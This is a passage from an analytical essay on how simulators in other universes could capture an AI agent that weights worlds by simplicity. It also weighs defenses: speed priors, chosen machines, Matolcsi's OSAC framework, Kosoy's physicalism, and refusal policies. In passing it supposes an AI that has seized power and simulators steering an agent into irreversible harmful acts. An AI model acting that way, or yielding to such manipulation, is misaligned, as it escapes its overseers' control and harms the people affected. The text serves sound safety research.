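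The critic's doubts matter here too, because the new AI would have to work out what the simulators want. If it could learn nothing about their goals, it might have to divide the universe among every possible set of goals. If each set takes 100 bits to specify, there are about 10^30 of them, so each would get about a hundred-millionth of a planet, which is too little to motivate most simulators.

### What competition does to the return on simulations

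When only one group is simulating an agent, running more simulations eventually stops helping because the agent already complies. But if rival groups are simulating it too, each needs to run more whenever the others do.

Suppose several groups value an agent's universe at V and each gets a share in proportion to the simulations it runs. A group that spends x when the others spend X in total gets x/(x + X) of the universe. Spending slightly more is worthwhile as long as

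V × X/(x + X)² > 1.

With N equal groups, each stops spending at V(N − 1)/N². Two groups each spend a quarter of V and make a profit of a quarter. Ten groups each spend 9% of V and make a profit of only 1%. Together, the ten spend 90% of the prize's value competing for it, so most of the prize is used up, as in the obelisk race.

Groups that compete by offering the agent resources for its cooperation may also gain little, but the agent receives what they spend. If ten rival groups competed by running simulations instead, they might use up 90% of a universe's value without making the agent any better off.

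## Changing the weighting or the decision rule to shut simulators out

Since an agent can't rely on rival simulators to cancel each other out, its designers could change how it weights worlds, or how it uses the weights, so that simulators have nothing to gain from trying to capture it.

### A penalty for long computations

The universal prior ignores running time, so a program that needs 10^100 steps gets the same weight as a program of the same length that needs ten. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber thought that if a computer is generating our world, it probably has limited resources, so results that take longer to compute should be less likely. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), he proposed that everything that takes more than t steps to compute should share a total probability proportional to 1/t. He presented this weighting as the speed prior in a separate paper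 in 2002.

*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) explains the idea with a monkey typing at random. The monkey must first type a time limit and then a program, and the output counts only if the program finishes in time. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that a program n bits long that runs for t steps gets a weight of about

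2^-2n ÷ t.

They also propose a variant with a weight of 2^-n ÷ t. Doubling the running time halves the weight in both this variant and Schmidhuber's version, but an extra bit of length divides the weight by two in the variant and by four in Schmidhuber's.

In 2026 a reader suggested to Matolcsi that the speed prior could be a defence against obelisks and printed worlds. Matolcsi concluded that it would hardly affect them, because its penalty grows only with the logarithm of the running time. Aliens who lived six billion years after the Big Bang would have an advantage of about one bit over us, and we could easily make up for that with a bigger obelisk.

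The reader replied that a program might have to run the universe very far into the future to find the largest obelisk. Suppose it searches the first trillion years, about 72 times the present age of the universe. The search loses about six bits if the number of steps grows in proportion to time, and about 25 bits if it grows with the fourth power of time because the program has to track an expanding region of space. In the earlier example, the obelisk shortened the pointer by 140 bits. Those bits count double in Schmidhuber's version, so the speed prior makes the obelisk more valuable.

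Printed worlds also survive. The printed program already contains the uploaded people, so their new lives can begin as soon as a program has run the old universe up to the printing. In the earlier example, a moment in the new world had a 20-bit lead over a moment in the old one. Under the variant by Filan and colleagues, the new moment would lose that lead only if computing it took about a million times as many steps as computing the old universe's whole history.

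A much stronger penalty on computation might shut simulators out, but Matolcsi pointed out that an ordinary human life also takes a great deal of computation, since a program has to run 13 billion years of history first. If long histories lost enough weight, the agent should believe that the world began yesterday. One commenter on a post by Wyeth preferred a hard limit, giving equal weight to every program of a fixed length that finishes within a fixed time. Another replied that such limits usually exclude our own universe.

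The speed prior does more against simulators who have to search for the agent. In the earlier comparison, describing the agent directly took 400 bits, and describing it through a simpler universe took 230. Suppose the simulators found the agent by running every possible 200-bit set of laws. This takes 2^200 times as long as running the agent's universe once, so it adds 200 bits to the 230. The table leaves out the time for one run of the agent's universe, which is the same for both descriptions.

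| Weighting | Direct description | Through the simulators | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | 400 bits | 230 bits | Simulators lead by 170 |
| Speed prior, variant by Filan and colleagues | 400 bits | 430 bits | Simulators trail by 30 |
| Speed prior, Schmidhuber's version | 800 bits | 660 bits | Simulators lead by 140 |

More hardware wouldn't help the simulators, because a program that computes their universe has to compute everything their hardware does. A shortcut would help, such as a search method a billion times faster, which would make up the 30 bits in the second row.

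Simulators who live in a universe like the agent's don't need a search of this kind. If they run their simulations a billion years after the agent's decision, the speed prior penalizes them by about a tenth of a bit. It therefore does almost nothing to stop them from running more copies or rerunning a single decision.

It does block Kaarel's shortcut to Boltzmann brains. A brain takes so long to form by chance that the copy would lose about 10^26 bits, roughly one for each atom, and its measure would again be practically zero.

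The speed prior also has odd consequences. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) lists several predictions that follow if our universe is a sample from it. The chance that the universe will last a thousand times longer than it already has is at most about one in a thousand. Events that look random, such as neutron decay, must come from a fast hidden algorithm. Large quantum computers won't work well, because the universe would need too much computation to run them. An agent that uses the prior to set how much it cares about each world doesn't have to believe these predictions, but it would care very little about worlds where they are false.

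An agent could at least compute the speed prior in principle, which is impossible for the universal prior. According to Filan and colleagues, computing Schmidhuber's version takes exponential time, and computing their own version takes doubly exponential time.

### Weighting distributions instead of histories

Matolcsi prefers a smaller change, which he made for a different reason. In the version of UDASSA he started from, moments with very long descriptions have very little measure in total. But quantum events constantly produce such moments. If an agent writes down the results of a thousand quantum coin flips, the record will usually take about a thousand bits to describe. Under this weighting, the agent should expect that its record isn't random and that some short algorithm produced it. Schmidhuber accepted a similar conclusion, but Matolcsi found it suspicious.

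He therefore lets a program describe a probability distribution instead of a single history. A program for "a thousand fair coin flips" might take 50 bits, so the 2^1000 possible records share a total weight of 2^-50. Each gets 2^-1050, but the agent should no longer be surprised to have one of them. The same change lets the laws of physics contain a constant with no pattern in its digits.

The change is smaller than it sounds because, as Filan and colleagues note, the usual universal prior is already equivalent to a mixture of distributions that gives simpler ones more weight. A 50-bit program can copy out whatever bits follow it, so the coin flips that determine the program also determine the record. The demand for hidden algorithms arises only under a stricter rule that makes even the combined weight of long descriptions negligible.

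This doesn't put the simulators at a disadvantage. In the earlier example, they imitated a million agents equally, each with a 230-bit description. "Pick at random one of the agents they imitate" is a simple distribution that gives each agent the same weight as before. "Pick a random moment near the largest obelisk" is another. Matolcsi acknowledges that moments with short descriptions still get far more than a proportional share of the weight.

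He thinks the change deals well with Boltzmann brains, because almost all of them experience chaos and an agent that sees an orderly world can ignore those. But Kaarel's shortcut seems to work here too. A program could pick an ordinary moment at random and then find the first copy of that moment in the soup of atoms, so every brain it found would remember an orderly world.

### Choosing a machine that favours the agent

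The length of a program depends on the universal machine, so designers could choose a machine on which simulators take many bits to describe. Such a machine always exists, but choosing it is hard to justify. Neth contrasts natural machines with "gruesome" ones. On a natural machine, an endless string of zeros has a shorter program than ten zeros followed by endless ones. On a gruesome machine, the second string has the shorter program, so after seeing ten zeros the agent expects a one. The theory does not determine which machine is right. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi makes the same point with a machine that has "Bigfoot is next door" built into its language.

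If the designers build the agent's laws and address into the machine, so that the agent's moment takes 10 bits instead of 400, simulators who need 230 bits will need 220 more than the agent's moment does. But the agent's moment will also have 2^390 times the measure of an ordinary moment elsewhere in its own universe, so the agent would hardly care about anyone far away. Someone else could just as easily build in the simulators' landmark. The chosen machine protects the agent only because its designers have stipulated that simulators count for little.

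Defenders of the universal prior answer that the choice of machine matters less as data accumulates. Neth's dilemma is that this is guaranteed only for a prior that nobody can compute. Computable approximations do not always converge in this way, so the choice of machine may always matter for an agent that uses one.

The speed prior may be even more sensitive to the choice of machine, because machines differ in speed. If one machine needs t steps for a task and another needs t², a history that takes 2^400 steps on the first machine has a penalty of 400 bits there and 800 bits on the second.

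A reviewer of Xu's post pointed to a different guarantee. With enough data, the universal prior predicts as well as the best program in any computable world, so simulators who keep feeding an agent false predictions will lose their influence. But the guarantee can fail if the world reacts to the predictions, and nobody can calculate how much data is enough. Simulators may also need only one false prediction, if it leads to an irreversible decision before they lose their influence.

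### Refusing to count manufactured measure

Dai saw the lack of a uniquely suitable machine as a reason to stop looking for an objective measure. Dai's 2007 post *against UD+ASSA, part 2* adds that computation is only a small part of mathematics, so a weighting over programs gives no weight to structures that no program can produce. Dai tried weighting sets by how briefly a formal set theory could describe them, but this only raised the question of which set theory to use. Dai then decided to treat the weights as how much one cares about each outcome.

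An agent that chooses its own weights can refuse to give a world extra weight when someone has manipulated the measure to favor it. *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (Matolcsi, 2026) develops this idea into a framework called Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care (OSAC). Matolcsi is confident that the weights he would settle on after long reflection would include a "no shenanigans" clause. If aliens build the largest obelisk or print a world's program across their galaxies, he doesn't care more about the result. He thinks any formally defined weighting will be open to such tricks, and he sees no obligation to make his values mathematically elegant.

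Under OSAC, an agent cares about several distributions of worlds and moments, and each has a fixed share of its total concern. Suppose one distribution covers all of space and time and has a 2% share. If the agent fills an extra thousandth of that distribution with happy lives, it gains a thousandth of 2%, or 0.002% of everything it could want. If astronomers discover that there are a hundred times as many stars as they thought, the share stays at 2%. Fixed shares also limit simulators. If they can affect only a distribution with a share of one in 20,000, they can't offer a reward worth more than that share.

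Matolcsi gives mathematical simplicity only about 0.1% of his initial concern. The rest goes to other weightings, such as how dramatic, good or beautiful a world is. But our world looks simple, not dramatic. To influence the most dramatic worlds from here, he would need a simulator in one of them, something like a deity who creates simple-looking worlds and rescues people from them.

He gives 0.1% weight to the idea that simple-looking worlds are the best place from which to influence the others, then divides by four because the story is unnatural. His influence on the other worlds is therefore about 0.025%, compared with 0.1% for simple worlds, or a fifth of the total. He lowers that share to a tenth because living at a crucial time in history matters less if a deity is in charge, and then to about 1% because he has so little idea what any deity would want.

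But this reduction applies only to exotic simulators. Matolcsi still gives a lot of weight to simulators in other mathematically simple worlds, because he finds it easier to see how trade with them could work. OSAC therefore rules out obelisks and printed worlds, but not simulators with simpler laws or those who offer real planets.

Matolcsi gives some weight to how well the average living being fares, but this may not stop simulators from gaining influence by copying minds. Suppose an agent gives this average a 10% share of its total weight, and simulators run 999 minds for each unsimulated one. The simulators then control 99.9% of that share, or 9.99% of everything the agent cares about. Their influence stays below 10%, but they can get nearly all of that 10% by running enough minds.

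Matolcsi notices a similar problem himself. Under OSAC, someone who only wants to reduce suffering has a reason to fill the stars with happy people, because this makes suffering a smaller part of the average life, even though the victims are no better off. He calls this the weirdest conclusion of the framework and compares it to drawing measure away from suffering by building obelisks.

The refusal can be consistent, since values can have exceptions and most people's have many, but the clause doesn't say clearly what it excludes. Two civilizations might build identical obelisks, one to gain measure and the other for glory. Physicists probably made the coldest spot in the universe without thinking about measure, though it may give everyone near it a shorter description. If the clause depends on motives, the agent has to guess the motives of builders in other universes, and simulators could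 disguise a landmark as a scientific instrument.

Matolcsi worries that he could adjust the weights in any dilemma until he got the answer he wanted. He proposes having different people apply the framework separately to new dilemmas to see whether they agree. Until someone tries this, the clause works more as a decision not to accept certain conclusions than as a rule for predicting which ones to reject.

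Ngo also thinks agents choose their weights. In the comments on *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case*, he suggests that an agent's copies form a kind of coalition, and that copies with more effect on the world around them become more central to it. A copy in a brief simulation would then matter little to the coalition, even if it were easy to locate. This reason for ignoring such copies doesn't depend on anyone's motives. It doesn't protect against simulators who give their copies real influence, but those simulators have to give up something valuable.

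### Removing the agent's special point of view

Kosoy thinks the attack doesn't depend much on the details of the universal prior, and would also threaten an agent with a speed prior. In her view, it works only if the agent prefers simple explanations, its hypotheses are about its own stream of observations, and it is clever enough to work out what kinds of civilizations exist in other universes. Any powerful agent needs to prefer simple explanations, and it would be dangerous to rely on an agent not being that clever. She therefore wants to remove the second condition, which she calls cartesianism.

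She illustrates the problem with a story in which wizards summon a brilliant being with no memories and ask it to save their world. The being soon works out the laws of nature there, but wonders why it is the summoned being and not a milkmaid or a patch of seawater. Simulators would explain this well, because they would be far more interested in the summoned being than in a milkmaid. They explain only why the being has this point of view, and don't explain the laws of that world especially well.

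Each hypothesis considered by an agent that weights worlds by simplicity must include a bridge rule, which maps events in the world to the agent's observations. Hypotheses in which simulators produce those observations need a shorter rule, because simulators can put their output somewhere easy to describe.

Kosoy proposes physicalism instead. A physicalist hypothesis describes a universe and the computations in it, without singling out anyone's observations. The agent is one of those computations. It considers which universes would run its program and judges each action by what those universes would contain if it took that action. The hypothesis has no bridge rule, so simulators can't gain an advantage by shortening it.

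Physicalism should stop landmarks from helping, because a short pointer no longer adds weight. If the agent cares only about which computations a universe runs, and not how often, a million identical copies also count for no more than one. Simulators with simpler laws are harder to exclude. Of their 170-bit lead in the earlier example, 120 bits came from the shorter route to the agent and 50 from their shorter laws. If physicalism removed only the 120 bits, they would still have 2^50 times the agent's weight.

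Kosoy presented her diagnosis informally. She suspects, but has not proved, that physicalists living in the same world would come to agree about it, unlike the oracle and the farmer in Matolcsi's story. Another researcher doubted that programmers would have such fine control over how an AI forms hypotheses. People don't seem to be born with one bridge rule rather than another, and if they have any, they probably learn them.

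He suggested making the AI reluctant to change its whole view of the world because of arguments about simulators. When such an argument conflicted with its other motives, it would stop and ask a human. Kosoy replied that an AI that stopped at every small conflict would never do anything. If its designers let it ignore small conflicts, the simulators would still capture it, because their hypothesis would seem astronomically more likely than the true one and the AI would see almost no conflict.

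She also thinks a cartesian agent might learn to reason like a physicalist by itself. One of its hypotheses could contain a physicalist reasoner that makes good predictions about the world. But that reasoner would have its own goals, so the agent might escape the simulators' influence and come under the reasoner's instead.

### Caring only about the makers' own world

Designers could keep the weights and change which results matter to the agent. The commenter who wanted an oracle to care only about its accuracy in its makers' unsimulated world proposed such a rule. An agent with this rule gives no value to events in a simulation or in the simulators' own universe. The gain in the yielding condition is then always zero, so simulators can't make the agent yield by using extra copies, landmarks, simpler laws, payments or threats.

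Switching to causal decision theory, in which an agent considers only what its own choice will cause, would not have the same effect. One commenter on Wyeth's post expected such an agent to be safer because it makes no deals with agents in distant universes. Another answered that if 99.9% of the agent's copies are in simulations that reward compliance, it will comply because it expects the reward. If the simulators don't deliver it, the agent may find out only after it has done something irreversible.

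An agent that is indifferent to simulations can cause serious harm if simulated people matter. Suppose there are a million simulated Earths for each unsimulated one, and the agent can prevent a minor injury outside the simulations by doing something that would kill everyone in them. Under this rule, it should do so. If the agent exists only in simulations, all its actions have the same value, so the rule gives it no basis for choosing between them.

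The agent would also turn down good trades. For example, an AI that had seized power and cared only about its own unsimulated world would not spare humanity in return for ten planets elsewhere. Designers could soften the rule by counting results outside the makers' world at a thousandth of their usual value. But simulators could overcome this discount by running a thousand times as many copies, or by saving ten bits in some other way.

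### A policy of never rewarding capture

An agent could also keep caring about simulations but adopt a policy of never doing what simulators want if they are running the simulation to influence the agent. Another commenter on Wyeth's post argued that such simulators will try to influence an agent only if they expect to succeed. In the earlier example, they used the resources of about 100 stars for each agent they found, and they would gain nothing in return if the agent never complied.

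The objection to a policy of ignoring simulators is that an agent needs a model of its situation before it can apply any policy, and that model comes from its prior. The agent simply believes that most of its available actions will turn out terribly, and nothing identifies this belief as the simulators' hypothesis. It can't ignore the belief on the suspicion that simulators are manipulating it, because that suspicion is also a belief.

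The commenter answered that the agent should ask what the simulators would have done if it were the kind of agent that refuses. They would never simulate such an agent, so their hypothesis loses its support. To reason this way, the agent must work out what would follow if its own decision procedure gave a different answer, and nobody has a complete formal theory of how to do that. The agent must also know why its model predicts what it does, so this approach may not work for a system that only predicts.

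Training might teach an AI to refuse to act on simulation threats or offers without anyone writing down a rule. A commenter on the oracle story argued that if an AI took hypothetical simulators seriously, any user could manipulate it by claiming to be one, so developers would train this out of commercial systems long before those systems became superhuman. This seems likely for crude claims in a user's message. It is less clear that the habit would extend to an argument the AI worked out for itself.

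A blanket refusal also rejects offers the agent would have good reason to accept. To keep those offers, the agent has to distinguish capture from trade. It could do this by giving everything the weight it would have had if nobody had tried to influence the agent. Copies that exist only to sway the agent would then have no weight, and a planet beside an obelisk would have no more weight than any other planet. Ten real planets offered in exchange for one would still be worth ten, so the agent could accept.

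This version of the policy uses Matolcsi's refusal to count manufactured measure, and the agent still has to guess why the simulators built what they did. It also doesn't remove the advantage of simulators with simpler laws. They didn't manufacture their measure, so the agent could still consider it fair to trade a thousand galaxies for one of their planets.
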